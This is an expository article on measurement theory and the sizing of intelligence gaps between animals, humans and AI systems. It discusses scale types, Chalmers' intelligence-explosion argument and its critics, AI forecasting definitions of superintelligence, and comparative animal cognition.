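# Measuring the size of intelligence gaps between species or AI systems

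## What it takes to compare two gaps in intelligence

An intelligence gap is the difference in intelligence between two agents, species or successive AI systems, treated as a quantity. People often compare such gaps. Reviewers call a new AI model a big leap or a small increment over the last one. The philosopher David Chalmers wrote of machines as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. Forecasters argue over whether the steps between models are growing. Whether these comparisons mean anything definite depends on questions about measurement that physicists and psychologists faced long before language models existed.

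Ranking chimpanzees, humans and two AI models by intelligence isn't enough to tell whether the step from chimpanzee to human is larger than the step from one model to its successor. Humans are more intelligent than chimpanzees, the new model is more intelligent than the old one, and we can assume for the sake of argument that both models are more intelligent than humans. Scoring the chimpanzee, the human, the old model and the new model 1, 2, 3, 4 fits this ranking and makes the two steps equal. Scores of 1, 2, 3, 50 also fit it but make the step between the models far larger, while scores of 1, 48, 49, 50 fit it and make the step between the species far larger.

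A ranking is enough to show which of two gaps is larger when one gap contains the other. For example, if both models ranked between the chimpanzee and the human, the gap between the models would lie inside the gap between the species and so be smaller. Comparing gaps that don't overlap, or that overlap only partly, takes more than a ranking.

### Order, intervals and ratios

*On the Theory of Scales of Measurement*, by the psychologist Stevens (1946), gives the standard account of what else it takes to compare gaps. A nineteen-member committee of the British Association for the Advancement of Science had spent seven years on whether anyone can measure human sensation, and had made little progress. Stevens proposed a more tractable question: which changes to a scale's numbers would leave them just as useful?

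An *ordinal* scale shows only the order of the things it ranks. For example, the Mohs scale ranks minerals from 1 to 10 by which one scratches which, and scoring four minerals 1, 4, 9 and 16 would record their order as well as 1, 2, 3 and 4. An ordinal scale permits any *monotone rescaling*, which replaces the scores with new numbers that keep the order but may change the distances between them.

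On an *interval* scale, equal differences between numbers represent equal differences in the quantity measured, but the zero is a convention. Temperature in degrees Celsius is the usual example. The only permitted change to an interval scale is to multiply by a positive constant and then add a constant, as in converting Celsius to Fahrenheit by multiplying by 1.8 and adding 32. The steps from 10 to 20°C and from 20 to 30°C are equal, and they remain equal in Fahrenheit, at 18 degrees each. The claim that 20°C is twice as hot as 10°C does not hold in Fahrenheit, because 68 isn't twice 50. Length is measured on a *ratio* scale, which has a true zero and permits only multiplication by a positive constant, as in converting metres to inches. A plank twice as long as another in metres is therefore twice as long in inches too.

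The philosopher Larroulet Philippi (2021), in *On Measurement Scales*, gives the working rule that goes with this classification: from a set of measurements one may infer only the claims that stay true under every permitted rescaling. By that rule, comparing gaps that don't contain one another takes an interval scale. Stevens himself counted intelligence tests among the ordinal scales, though he added that they aim at being interval scales. He also offered a quick check. If squaring or cubing every value leaves a scale as fit for its purpose as before, it isn't an interval scale. (A university that admits the fifty best scorers on an exam would admit the same fifty after cubing the marks.)

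### Three systems that score 10, 20 and 40

Suppose AI systems A, B and C score 10, 20 and 40 on some test. Was the step from B to C bigger than the step from A to B? Every row below keeps the three systems in the same order.

| Rescaling of the score x | A | B | C | A to B | B to C | Second gap ÷ first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 10 | 20 | 40 | 10 | 20 | 2 |
| 3x + 7 | 37 | 67 | 127 | 30 | 60 | 2 |
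| logarithm, base 2 | 3.32 | 4.32 | 5.32 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| −60/x | −6 | −3 | −1.5 | 3 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| x² | 100 | 400 | 1600 | 300 | 1200 | 4 |

The second of two gaps can be larger than, equal to or smaller than the first, depending on how the same performance is measured. Suppose systems A, B and C finish 10, 20 and 40 tasks an hour. In tasks per hour, the gap between B and C is twice the gap between A and B. On a logarithmic scale the gaps are equal, because each system is twice as fast as the one before. In time per task, the second gap is half the first, because moving from A to B saves three minutes and moving from B to C saves a minute and a half.

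Raising the scores to a power *p* makes the second gap 2^*p* times the first. Positive powers can therefore produce any ratio above one, negative powers (with the sign flipped to keep the order) can produce any ratio below one, and the logarithm makes the gaps equal. Of the changes in the table, an interval scale permits only 3x + 7, which doesn't change the ratio of the gaps.

The same thing happens with real data. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, discusses two popular charts of AI progress. One plots a capability index, a single number that statisticians fit to each model's scores on many benchmarks, and it rises in a fairly straight line. The other plots the length of task a model can complete, and it rises exponentially. Lewis argues that they are essentially the same chart with the vertical axis transformed.

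### How a scale earns its equal units

People can measure a plank in equal units by laying copies of a one-foot rule end to end beside it and counting them. Luce and Suppes (1974), in *Theory of Measurement*, set out what must hold for this to work. The order in which the rods are laid must not matter, adding the same rod to both sides of a comparison must not change the result, and enough copies of a short rod must eventually exceed the length of any long one. Putting ten chimpanzees together does not produce the intelligence of a physicist, and Luce and Suppes note that nobody has found a suitable way of combining intelligence that would play the same role.

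Luce and Suppes also describe a way to measure without combining objects. It starts from comparisons between pairs, of the form "the gap between a and b is at least as large as the gap between c and d". If people or an experiment can provide such comparisons, and the comparisons satisfy certain consistency conditions, then an interval scale exists and only its unit and zero are open to choice.

"Hang together" has definite content here. Gaps must add: if the step from A to B matches the step from D to E, and the step from B to C matches the step from E to F, then the whole step from A to C must match the step from D to F. The comparisons must also survive an exchange of the middle terms. Writing φ for the score,

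φ(a) − φ(b) ≥ φ(c) − φ(d) exactly when φ(a) − φ(c) ≥ φ(b) − φ(d).

Anyone who thinks humans lead chimpanzees by at least as much as the new model leads the old one must also think humans lead the new model by at least as much as chimpanzees lead the old one. A lead counts as negative if the other side is ahead. Judgements that break this rule don't fit any interval scale.

Two more conditions are harder to meet for minds. First, there must be enough intermediate cases to match one gap against pieces of another, and no living species fill the range between chimpanzees and humans. Second, no gap may be infinitely larger than another, so enough copies of the smaller gap must exceed the larger one, just as enough short rods laid end to end exceed a long one. Someone who thinks that language gave humans an intelligence that no number of small improvements to a chimpanzee would ever reach rejects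 this condition, and so denies that the two gaps belong on a common interval scale.

The other way to establish equal units is to find a physical quantity that tracks the attribute by a law. A mercury thermometer, for example, treats equal expansions of mercury in a tube as equal degrees. But alcohol expands differently, so equal degrees by mercury aren't quite equal by alcohol. According to Eran Tal's encyclopedia entry *Measurement in Science*, the physicist Ernst Mach asked in 1896 which fluid expands evenly, and thought the question had no answer until people chose a standard fluid. But quantifying temperature eventually took much more than choosing a fluid, according to Larroulet Philippi's *Is Quantitative Measurement in the Human Sciences Doomed?*. Over centuries, researchers proposed relations between temperature and other quantities, shielded their instruments from disturbances such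 as changes in air pressure, and checked whether the resulting numbers predicted anything.

Mental ability also has quantities that might measure it, but so far no law links them to ability. Vocabulary, for example, can be counted in words, but in Lewis's example, going from 2,000 words to 3,000 isn't the same improvement as going from 30,000 to 31,000. If vocabulary correlates even loosely with ability, whoever knows more words is probably more able. Inferring how much more able they are requires a nearly exact relationship between the two.

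Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales*, try to set a unit by agreement, as was first done for the metre. They estimate what fraction *p* of the world's population would answer a test question correctly, using language models to extrapolate from school and cognitive tests, and they set the question's level at −log_B(*p*). With the base B at 10, one person in a hundred can answer a level-2 question, and one in a thousand can answer a level-3 question. This is a real unit, but it measures rarity among people. It remains an open question whether the step from one in ten to one in a hundred takes as much extra ability as the step from one in a hundred to one in a thousand. The formula also fails at the top of the scale, where talk of superintelligence begins, because a question that no human can answer has *p* = 0 and therefore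 no finite level.

### The requirements as they stand for AI

Perrier (2025), in *Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence*, restates these conditions for AI systems. Perrier defines measurement as assigning numbers to systems in a way that preserves the relation "at least as capable as". The type of scale depends on how much structure the systems themselves have. Perrier classes a benchmark leaderboard as ordinal. Training time, energy use and parameter count are ratio scales, but they measure what went into a system rather than its intelligence. Perrier's example of an interval scale, labelled hypothetical in the paper, is a capability score from item response theory, a statistical method that infers ability from answers to questions of varying difficulty.

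In the paper, Perrier proposes that anyone reporting a measurement declare the systems it covers, the numbers it uses, the mapping from systems to numbers, and the rescalings that leave its content unchanged. This list can test a claim such as "the latest model was a bigger leap than the one before". The models, the real numbers and a benchmark score fill the first three entries. The claim tends to fail at the fourth, because nothing about the benchmark rules out taking the logarithm of the scores, which can change which leap is bigger.

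If one model is better at mathematics and another at judging what people believe, it may be impossible to rank them, and then there is no single line on which to mark off gaps. Perrier lists this among the main obstacles. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, respond by giving each system a profile of eighteen scores, on abilities such as logical reasoning and on areas of knowledge. The gap between two profiles has eighteen components, so calling it larger than another gap requires deciding how to weigh them, unless it is larger on every component. Perrier's paper outlines a research programme and leaves the choice of scale type for each attribute of AI as a major open problem.

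### Between a ranking and a ruler

All of this assumes that gaps in intelligence have sizes, which some people deny. The physiologist Johannes von Kries, attacking nineteenth-century attempts to measure sensation, found it unfathomable that one pain might be exactly ten times as strong as another. The psychologist Joel Michell has more recently raised a similar objection. He argues that things can be ranked by an attribute even if the attribute has no amounts to measure, in which case better instruments won't help.

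Larroulet Philippi points out that this complaint differs from the common one that a particular test is distorted. Someone who suspects that benchmark scores are really the logarithm of capability already assumes that capability comes in amounts. If intelligence comes only in degrees, the question about chimpanzees and models has no answer. Larroulet Philippi thinks Michell's argument doesn't settle the matter, because Michell describes the attributes in a way that optimists about measurement needn't accept, but he leaves it to the optimists to show that the attributes do come in amounts.

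A scale can also fall between a bare ranking and an interval scale, and the chimpanzee question seems to have its best chance of an answer there. In *On Measurement Scales*, Larroulet Philippi argues that researchers often know something about their intervals, for instance that none is three or more times as large as any other. Such knowledge rules out many of the rescalings that an ordinal scale would permit. Friedrich Mohs believed that the steps on his hardness scale, apart from the last, weren't wildly unequal, and later work largely supported this. For the three systems above, suppose one had grounds to think that the true scale was the logarithm of the score, the raw score, or some power of the score between them. The second step would then be one to two times as large as the first. That answer is imprecise, but it rules out a slowdown in progress from one step to the next.

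People can sometimes tell which of two gaps is larger without a unit of measurement. Lewis gives the example of democracy. Iceland is more democratic than the United States, which is more democratic than North Korea, and the second gap is plainly much larger. The question about chimpanzees and AI models requires only this kind of judgement, but it is harder because people don't broadly agree on the answer as they do about North Korea.

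### Who, by how much, and what difference it makes

Much of the confusion about intelligence gaps comes from conflating three questions: who is more intelligent, by how much, and how much the difference matters in the world. Football illustrates the distinction. Zidane was clearly a better player than the average professional, but how much better is less clear. Lewis observes that great players are only slightly ahead on the things one can time or weigh; Zidane didn't run ten times faster or kick the ball ten times harder. Yet in championships and earnings, the best exceed the rest by orders of magnitude. These results are consistent with two explanations. Football may be a tournament in which a slight edge wins nearly all the prizes, or small advantages may compound into an enormous difference in ability that no one has learned to measure.

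Humans have built cities and gone to the Moon, but the size of those achievements likewise doesn't show how large the intelligence gap between humans and chimpanzees is. A modest difference might have produced them if it crossed some threshold, say in how well one generation can pass on what it has learned to the next. How results depend on ability also varies with the task. Lewis contrasts an autopilot, which may be useless until it is almost perfectly reliable, with scientific research, where a system that rarely succeeds could still be transformative.

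## Steps between generations, with another gap as the unit

Without a unit of intelligence, one can try to use a gap that everyone agrees is large as the unit, and specify another gap of the same size. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, uses the gap between a mouse and the most intelligent human. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), a forecast of when AI will reach various levels of ability, uses the gap between an ordinary professional and the best one. Both use their chosen gap to define how far above humans a machine must be to count as superintelligent.

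### Mouse, human, AI++

The statistician I. J. Good argued in 1965 that a machine better than people at every intellectual task would also be better at designing machines. It could therefore design a machine better than itself, which could do the same, and the result would be an "intelligence explosion". Chalmers wanted to state this argument so that critics could attack it premise by premise. He uses *AI* for a machine at least as intelligent as an average human, *AI+* for one more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and *AI++*, or superintelligence, for one at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. He assumes for now that some measure gives every system an intelligence value, and he stipulates that a system doesn't become more intelligent just by running faster.

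"As far beyond" can mean two things. Suppose a mouse scores 1 and the most intelligent human scores 100. If the distance is a difference, it is 99 points, and AI++ begins at 199, about twice the human score. If the distance is a ratio, the human has 100 times the mouse's score, and AI++ begins at 10,000. Starting from the human and adding 10% per generation, machines would pass the first threshold in the eighth generation and the second in the forty-ninth. (The scores of 1 and 100 are invented, of course, and other scores would move both thresholds.)

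### The induction

Let AI₁ be the first AI+, and let AI₀ be its creator, whether human or machine. Chalmers uses δ for the difference in intelligence between them, and counts one system as *significantly* more intelligent than another if it leads by at least δ. By definition, then, each later system AIₙ₊₁ is the creation of AIₙ and leads it by at least δ. The argument runs:

1. If there is AI+, there is an AI₁.
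2. Whenever there is an AIₙ, there will be an AIₙ₊₁, absent defeaters.
3. If there is an AIₙ for every n, there will be AI++.

It follows that if there is AI+, there will be AI++, unless a *defeater* prevents it. A defeater is anything that keeps systems from using their ability to create other systems, such as a war, a lack of interest, or a government ban.

The first premise is true by definition. The second rests on the claim that a system significantly more intelligent than another can create something significantly more intelligent than anything the other can create. AI₀ could create AI₁, so AI₁ can create something at least δ more intelligent than itself, and the same reasoning applies to AI₂. The third premise requires that enough steps of δ add up to a gap as large as the one between humans and mice.

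The size of δ depends on how far the first AI+ happens to exceed its creator. If that margin is small, each later step need only be equally small, which makes the second premise easier to believe but puts AI++ many more steps away. It is also unclear whose intelligence to subtract from the AI's, because real AI systems are built by companies whose engineers work with earlier models, and such a company has no agreed place on the scale.

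### Adding up the steps

Chalmers himself raises two objections about measurement. One is that if the argument succeeds on one measure of intelligence, it will almost certainly fail on some rescaled measure, perhaps a logarithmic one. He responds by considering only measures that fit people's intuitions well enough for AI++ to mean a machine far more intelligent than any human.

He also considers the objection that steps of size δ might never add up to the gap between AI+ and AI++, however many there are. This can't happen if intelligence scores are ordinary numbers and δ is fixed. The objector has to deny that δ and the larger gap can be measured on the same scale, as someone might deny for the gap that language created between chimpanzees and humans.

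To exclude this, Chalmers suggests treating δ as a ratio and AI++ as a fixed multiple of human intelligence, "100 times, say". If each generation has at least δ times the intelligence of the last, the nth has at least δⁿ times the original, so a hundredfold gain takes at most log 100 / log δ generations, rounded up. That is 49 generations for steps of 10% and 463 for steps of 1%. Chalmers also allows the argument to cover a limited number of generations, such as 100, if that is enough to reach superintelligence. For a hundredfold gain, each of those 100 steps must add at least 4.7%.

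The arithmetic works, but it relies on a scale with a true zero, since otherwise "100 times" has no fixed meaning. Suppose a series of machines has 2, 4, 8 and 16 times human intelligence, and keeps doubling without end. The seventh machine is the first to pass 100 times the human level. Taking the base-2 logarithm of each score and adding one keeps humans at 1 but gives the machines 2, 3, 4 and 5, so the ninety-ninth is the first to score 100 times the human level. Replacing each original score x with x/(x + 1) gives humans 1/2 and the machines 2/3, 4/5, 8/9 and 16/17, and no machine ever reaches twice the human score.

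Intuition can probably rule out the last of these scales, because a scale hardly measures what people mean by superintelligence if nothing on it could ever count as far more intelligent than a human. Intuition is much less help in choosing between the original score and its logarithm, and that choice determines whether AI++ takes seven generations or ninety-nine.

### Steps that shrink

Chalmers's example of how an intelligence explosion might fizzle out is a 10% gain that leads to a 5% gain in the next generation, then 2.5%, and so on. If the series starts from the most intelligent human, with a score of 100, the third generation scores about 118 (100 × 1.1 × 1.05 × 1.025). The fifth scores about 120.6, and no later generation exceeds about 121.4.

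The AI researcher Drew McDermott objected that Chalmers's argument is unsound because steps that shrink exponentially approach a limit. Chalmers (2012), in *The Singularity: A Reply*, answered that the definitions already exclude such steps, since each system must lead its creator by at least δ. If δ is 10% and the best machine that AI₁ can build is only 5% better than AI₁, that machine doesn't qualify as AI₂, so the series stops there and the second premise is false. The definition therefore keeps the argument valid, but whether the steps actually shrink remains open.

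Showing that intelligence has no upper limit would not be enough either. If successive gains are 10%, 5%, 3.3%, 2.5% and so on, with the nth gain equal to 10%/n, intelligence grows without limit, but so slowly that a hundredfold increase takes about 6 × 10¹⁹ generations.

Whether gains are shrinking can depend on the scale. If four successive systems get 80%, 90%, 95% and 97.5% of a set of tasks right, their scores rise by 12.5%, then 5.6%, then 2.6%, and can never pass 100%. But the systems make one error in every 5, 10, 20 and 40 tasks respectively, so by that count each is twice as good as the one before. People could cite the same results as evidence of either diminishing returns or steady doubling.

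### Do better minds make proportionately better designers?

The second premise rests on what Chalmers calls the *proportionality thesis*, the claim that increases in intelligence always lead to proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems. He considers it the most crucial assumption in the argument, and in 2012 he was mildly disappointed that none of the commentators on his paper had focused on it. For his argument, it is enough that the thesis holds for one class of systems, one value of δ and a limited number of generations.

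His evidence is brief. He expects a 10% gain in intellectual ability to bring breakthroughs that make the next gain larger than 10%. He also says that even among humans, small differences in design capacity seem to produce large differences in what people design. For example, he treats the difference in capacity between Alan Turing and an average person as small, yet Turing designed a computer and the average person designs nothing of importance.

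Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, objects that the Turing example comes from a single, unusually favourable moment, when easy discoveries still remained. A critic can grant that the thesis held in the 1940s and still deny that it holds through dozens of generations. Thorstad also accuses Chalmers of switching between intelligence and design capacity. Many of Turing's contemporaries were presumably more intelligent than he was but couldn't have designed a computer. Even if the thesis is only about design capacity, the example fails, because Turing's machines had no obvious ability to design anything, and his achievement suggests that his own design capacity was far above average rather than slightly above it.

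That last point seems right, and it partly concerns measurement. To show that a small difference between designers produced a large difference between designs, one has to measure both on the same scale. Chalmers calls the first difference small and the second large without giving such a scale.

Thorstad also gives general reasons to expect shrinking gains. He compares research to fishing in a pond that is never restocked, where the easiest fish are caught first and each later catch takes longer. A billion dollars of drug research, adjusted for inflation, yielded more than forty approved drugs in the United States in the 1950s, but less than one by the 2000s. Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, continued from 1971 to 2014 only because the industry kept adding labour and capital while its research productivity fell eighteenfold. Thorstad argues that replacing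 human researchers with machines wouldn't help, because the difficulty lies in the problems themselves.

These figures mostly concern how much effort a step takes, whereas the proportionality thesis concerns how large a step each generation can make. The steps could stay the same size and simply come more slowly. The AI Futures Model estimates the pace of progress once AI does all AI research and improves only in its choice of research directions and experiments. In the model's median case, each doubling of the speed-up that AI gives to research then takes 20% longer than the one before. If the first doubling took a year, seven doublings would take about thirteen years and multiply the speed-up by 128. In 38% of the model's simulations, the doublings come faster and faster. Thorstad's main target is the claim that machines will *quickly* become orders of magnitude more intelligent than people.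 Slow doublings would count against that claim but wouldn't refute the induction, which has no deadline.

Thorstad also reports that exponential growth in computing power has brought at best linear gains in chess and Go ratings, protein folding and weather prediction, but this comparison depends on the scales used. Equal differences in chess ratings correspond to equal odds of winning, so a linear rise in points is an exponential rise in the odds. His argument is stronger when he asks supporters of an intelligence explosion to specify what they are measuring. The number of transistors on the best chips rose from 3,500 in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022. If intelligence grew in proportion, computers became 33 million times more intelligent in fifty years. Supporters must either accept that figure and explain why a factor of 100 or 1,000 above humans would be so momentous, or find another measure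 on which the growth is still exponential.

Chalmers's 2012 paper, written long before Thorstad's, replies to worries of this kind. He expects the path from AI to AI++ to involve more than one method, because more intelligent systems would find new ones. They could also jump to a distant part of the space of possible designs instead of making small improvements to existing ones. He also thinks it would be extremely surprising if evolution had come close to the limits of what computation allows. These considerations make it plausible that there is a lot of room above humans, but they don't show that each generation would cross a proportionate share of it.

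He adds that speed could make up for a shortage of intelligence. A being that did in one second what took hundreds of geniuses on the Manhattan Project five years would be many levels beyond us, "if not human:mouse", then at least human to dog. This fits awkwardly with his stipulation that speed alone doesn't count as intelligence, though he concedes in the same paper that the two aren't easy to separate. The distinction matters a great deal here, because doing five years' work in a second is a speedup of about 160 million times, which under his stipulation adds nothing to the gap in intelligence.

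The most instructive challenge in the 2012 paper came from a teacher in a Berkeley audience, who pointed out that Good's reasoning seems to apply to teaching as well. A superteacher who surpassed every existing teacher at everything teachers do would also be better at training teachers, so the superteacher could train even better ones, and a "teaching explosion" would follow. Hardly anyone expects this. Chalmers suggests that a teacher who is 10% better may not produce pupils who are 10% better at teaching, and that the capacity of the human brain may bring diminishing returns. A defender of Good's argument can reply that machine design has no such ceiling, but that claim needs evidence from machines, because the argument has the same form in both cases.

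### Replacing intelligence with G and H

Many people deny that there is any single thing called intelligence, so Chalmers restates the argument using two capacities, G and H, instead. G is *self-amplifying*, which means that systems with more of it are proportionately better at creating systems with more of it. H is something people care about, such as the ability to do science or wage war, and it rises when G rises far enough. Programming ability might serve as G and some kind of reasoning ability as H. An explosion in G then produces an explosion in H, but if the two turn out not to be correlated, each generation will be better at programming and no better at anything else.

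In the formal version, G assigns each system a positive number, and G′(x) is the highest value of G that system x can give to a system it creates. G is self-amplifying, starting from us, if we can create a system with more G than we have, and if the following holds for any two systems a and b in the resulting line of descent where a has more G than b:

G′(a) / G′(b) ≥ G(a) / G(b).

If the best machine we can create has δ times our G, then by the inequality, the best machine it can create has at least δ times the G of the best we can create, or at least δ² times our own. The next has at least δ³ times our G, and so on. The condition on H is looser. It requires that for any level of H, every system above some level of G exceeds that level of H. If a hundredfold rise in H took a thousandfold rise in G, then 10% steps in G would produce it in 73 generations, instead of the 49 needed if a hundredfold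 rise in G were enough.

The link between G and H can be even looser, since G need only correlate with the ability to *create* systems that have H. In Chalmers's example, H is happiness, and better designers may be better at designing happy systems even if they are no happier themselves.

This version avoids the dispute over whether intelligence is one thing, but it still needs a scale for G. By definition, G measures a capacity if it puts systems in the right order, although Chalmers mentions that one might also want degrees of G to match degrees of the capacity. But the inequality compares ratios, which an order alone doesn't determine.

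Suppose the best machine any system can create has exactly 10% more G than its creator. Then the two sides of the inequality are equal, and G is self-amplifying. Now suppose we replace G with its base-10 logarithm. Two systems with G of 1,000 and 100 then score 3 and 2, and the best machines they can create score 3.041 and 2.041. The ratio of the creations' scores is 1.49 and the ratio of the creators' scores is 1.5, so the inequality fails. The capacity is no longer self-amplifying, even though the machines' abilities haven't changed. Squaring or cubing G would not have changed the result, because it raises both sides to the same power. The condition on H uses only "more" and "less", so it still holds after any monotone rescaling that doesn't put a ceiling on either score.

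One solution is to choose a G that people can count. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, favour basing forecasts on *coding uplift*, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at AI companies. This is at least a ratio of two amounts of work, but it has two natural zero points. Surveys of Anthropic's employees suggest that uplift there rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, a 3.2-fold increase. The forecasters track uplift minus one, so that an AI that gives no help scores zero, and by that measure the increase was twelvefold. Coding uplift also covers only part of what G′ requires, because it measures how much a system helps its designers, not how good a successor it could design.

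### Twice the gap between the median and the best

The AI Futures Project uses a gap between humans as its unit, since there are plenty of people to compare. It first used this unit in April 2025, in *Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025), to define a *superintelligent AI researcher*. The gap between this system and one that matches the best human researcher is twice the gap between the best researcher and the median one at a leading AI company. *Takeoff Forecast* defines this as twice the difference in the logarithm of skill. It also describes it as "2 doublings more", which is equivalent only if the best researcher is two doublings above the median. If the best researcher were eight times as skilled as the median (three doublings), the first definition would put the AI six doublings above the best researcher, at 64 times their skill, while the second would put it five doublings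 above, at 32 times.

The project's current definitions are in its December 2025 model. An *artificial superintelligence* (ASI) is a system that leads the best humans by twice as much as the best humans lead the median professional, in nearly every kind of cognitive work. The August 2026 update still forecasts when ASI will arrive and doesn't redefine it.

The notes to the model explain what "2x" means. Imagine drawing endless people from the process that produced the actual population, for example by sampling parallel Earths. Find the percentile at which the AI would stand among them, then convert it into standard deviations above the median, using the bell curve. Writing s for the result, a superintelligent AI researcher satisfies

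s(AI) − s(best) = 2 × (s(best) − s(median)).

The median is at zero, so the AI must be three times as many standard deviations above it as the best human.

This procedure deals with one of Chalmers's problems, because a percentile depends only on order and so no monotone rescaling of the underlying ability can change the answer. The equal units come from choosing to use a bell curve, as they do in IQ scores. The project's figures for *research taste*, the skill of choosing research directions and learning from experiments, show how much the answer depends on that choice. The model puts top researchers at the 99.9th percentile and assumes that the logarithm of taste follows a bell curve. Its original version gave these researchers 3.7 times the median researcher's taste. The table applies "twice the gap" to them in three ways.

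| Quantity in which the gap doubles | Machine's taste ÷ median researcher's | Machine's taste ÷ top researcher's | How rare such a person would be |
|---|---|---|---|
| taste itself | 9.1 | 2.5 | one in 11 million |
| logarithm of rarity | 11.5 | 3.1 | one in 250 million |
| standard deviations, or logarithm of taste | 51 | 14 | one in 10²⁰ |

The second row measures people the way Romero and colleagues measure test questions, by the logarithm of how few people reach a given level. On that scale, about thirty people alive today would count as superintelligent researchers if everyone trained for the job. The project's own rule, in the last row, puts the threshold much higher, at a level that none of the roughly 100 billion people who have ever lived would be at all likely to reach.

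Even when its definition stays the same, the unit's size changes with estimates of the people who define it. In August 2026 Lifland raised his estimate of the top researchers' advantage from 3.7 to 4 after seeing early results from a new evaluation of research taste. This raises the threshold in the last row from 51 times the median to 64 times. Halstead's estimate of 4.35 raises it to 82 times.

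Population size matters too. The best of a million people is about 4.8 standard deviations above the median, while the best of a thousand is about 3.1 above it. Tripling these figures gives thresholds of 14.3 and 9.3, so the bar for superintelligence would be higher in a large profession than in a small one. To address this, the project's definition of ASI takes "the median professional" to be the median that would result if everyone who sat the SAT, the American college admissions test, had trained for the job. This makes professions comparable, but it means comparing machines with a hypothetical workforce.

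Using a particular gap as the unit sets the unit's size at one point on the scale, but doesn't determine what counts as an equal gap elsewhere. Two thermometers with different fluids can agree at the freezing and boiling points of water and still disagree about which temperature is as far above boiling as boiling is above freezing. Chalmers leaves the judgment of which gaps are equal to intuition, while the AI Futures Project has a definite rule. That rule can be tested on people, but only up to the level of the most able person. The best of all eight billion would be about 6.3 standard deviations above the median, and the threshold for a superintelligent researcher is 9.3.

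## Whether species and machines can be placed on one scale

The gap between mice and humans can serve as a unit for measuring machines only if all three can be placed on one scale, and that may not be possible. If one animal beats another at some tasks and loses at others, there may be no fact about which is more intelligent, let alone by how much.

### Profiles that cross

Suppose researchers give four animals a test of spatial memory and a test of causal reasoning, then average the two scores. (The scores here are invented.)

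| Animal | Spatial memory | Causal reasoning | Average if memory counts triple | Average if reasoning counts triple |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mouse | 1 | 4 | 1.75 | 3.25 |
| Monkey | 5 | 6 | 5.25 | 5.75 |
| Ape | 7 | 12 | 8.25 | 10.75 |
| Food-storing bird | 9 | 3 | 7.5 | 4.5 |

The bird ranks above the monkey if memory is given triple weight, but below it if reasoning is. Saying which is really more intelligent would require knowing the correct weights, and it's unclear what would make any weights correct.

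The weights don't change the order of mouse, monkey and ape, because each scores higher than the one before on both tests. But they do change which step is larger. If memory counts three times as much as reasoning, the step from mouse to monkey is 3.5 points and the step from monkey to ape is 3. If reasoning counts three times as much as memory, the steps are 2.5 and 5.

Weighting every score equally isn't neutral, because the result depends on the scale used for each test. If the examiners had marked reasoning out of 60 instead of 20, every reasoning score would have tripled, and reasoning would have had three times the influence on the sum of the two scores. Equal weights therefore make sense only if a point of memory is worth as much as a point of reasoning.

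The objection to a single scale would be much weaker if, when two species or systems were compared, one usually did at least as well as the other on every ability, or if one underlying capacity drove all the scores. Psychologists who study animals have argued about both possibilities for decades. More recently, AI researchers have tried giving each ability its own scale.

### The ladder

In the 1960s the psychologist M. E. Bitterman compared goldfish, turtles, pigeons, rats and monkeys on two learning tasks. In one, the experimenter repeatedly switched which of two options earned a reward. Rats got better at coping with the switches and goldfish seemed at the time not to, so Bitterman classed each species' performance as "ratlike" or "fishlike". Turtles were ratlike when choosing between places and fishlike when choosing by sight. Bitterman concluded that, moving up the scale of species,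 new ways of learning appear in spatial problems before they appear in visual ones.

William Hodos and C. B. G. Campbell argued in 1969 that species can't be ranked on a single scale. *The comparative psychology of intelligence* (Macphail, 1987) recounts their argument. The idea of a ladder of species goes back to Aristotle, and Darwin's theory replaced it with a branching tree. All living species sit at the tips of the branches, so rats are not higher than goldfish and did not descend from them. Comparing one living fish with one living mammal therefore can't show how intelligence evolved.

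Macphail accepts this criticism, but it only rules out ranking species by ancestry. We can rank cars by top speed without assuming that slow cars are the ancestors of fast ones. Macphail thinks it reasonable to call one species more intelligent than another if it can solve a wider range of problems.

He also describes what would make a ladder legitimate. If evolution added mental mechanisms in the same order in every lineage, and each new mechanism depended on all the earlier ones, any species with a later mechanism would also have the earlier ones. If the mechanisms alone determined performance, profiles would then never cross. The psychologist Gary Greenberg defended a modified ladder along these lines, with increasingly complex levels, and Thomas proposed a hierarchy of eight levels for comparing animals' intelligence.

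If such a hierarchy is right, it answers the objection about order, but it doesn't show how far apart the levels are. The step from level 3 to level 4 may not be the same size as the step from level 4 to level 5.

### The case for no differences at all

Macphail surveyed the experiments and found no demonstrated difference in intelligence among non-human vertebrates, either of degree or of kind. When one species solves a problem and another fails, the cause may be what he calls a *contextual variable*. The second species may want the reward less, see the stimuli less clearly, or have wings when the task is easier with hands. Experimenters can't equalise these variables, since it makes no sense to ask whether a fish is exactly as hungry as a rat. They can only repeat the experiment under many conditions and see whether the species still fails.

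Several apparent differences between species have disappeared on further testing. In one experiment, rats that had been running for 256 food pellets suddenly got only 16, and slowed to below the speed of rats that had only ever received 16. Goldfish whose reward dropped from 40 worms to 4 kept swimming as fast as before. Bitterman inferred that rats form expectations and fish don't, because fish can't link one stimulus with another, but his own later experiment showed that goldfish do form such links. Rats also didn't slow down in this way when experimenters weakened the sugar solution at the end of a runway.

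In 1981 researchers reported that pigeons did worse than rats in a maze whose arms radiate from a centre, where the animal must remember which arms it has already emptied. Four years later, another team made fairly small changes to the maze and the training. Their pigeons did as well as the earlier rats and far better than the earlier pigeons. The 1981 scores were therefore a poor measure of the gap between the two species, because they depended so much on the maze and the training.

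Macphail proposed accepting the null hypothesis that nonhuman species do not differ in intelligence until someone disproved it. He attributed humans' superior intelligence to an inborn device for acquiring language. If he was right, a mouse is as intelligent as a chimpanzee, and Chalmers's gap between mouse and human is the same size as the gap between chimpanzee and human.

Failing to demonstrate a difference does not demonstrate equality. Macphail would accept a difference only after one species had failed repeatedly under varied conditions, and Thomas called this unfair because failures are hard to publish. In an earlier paper, *Vertebrate Intelligence*, Macphail had found little evidence that researchers exaggerate the role of contextual variables.

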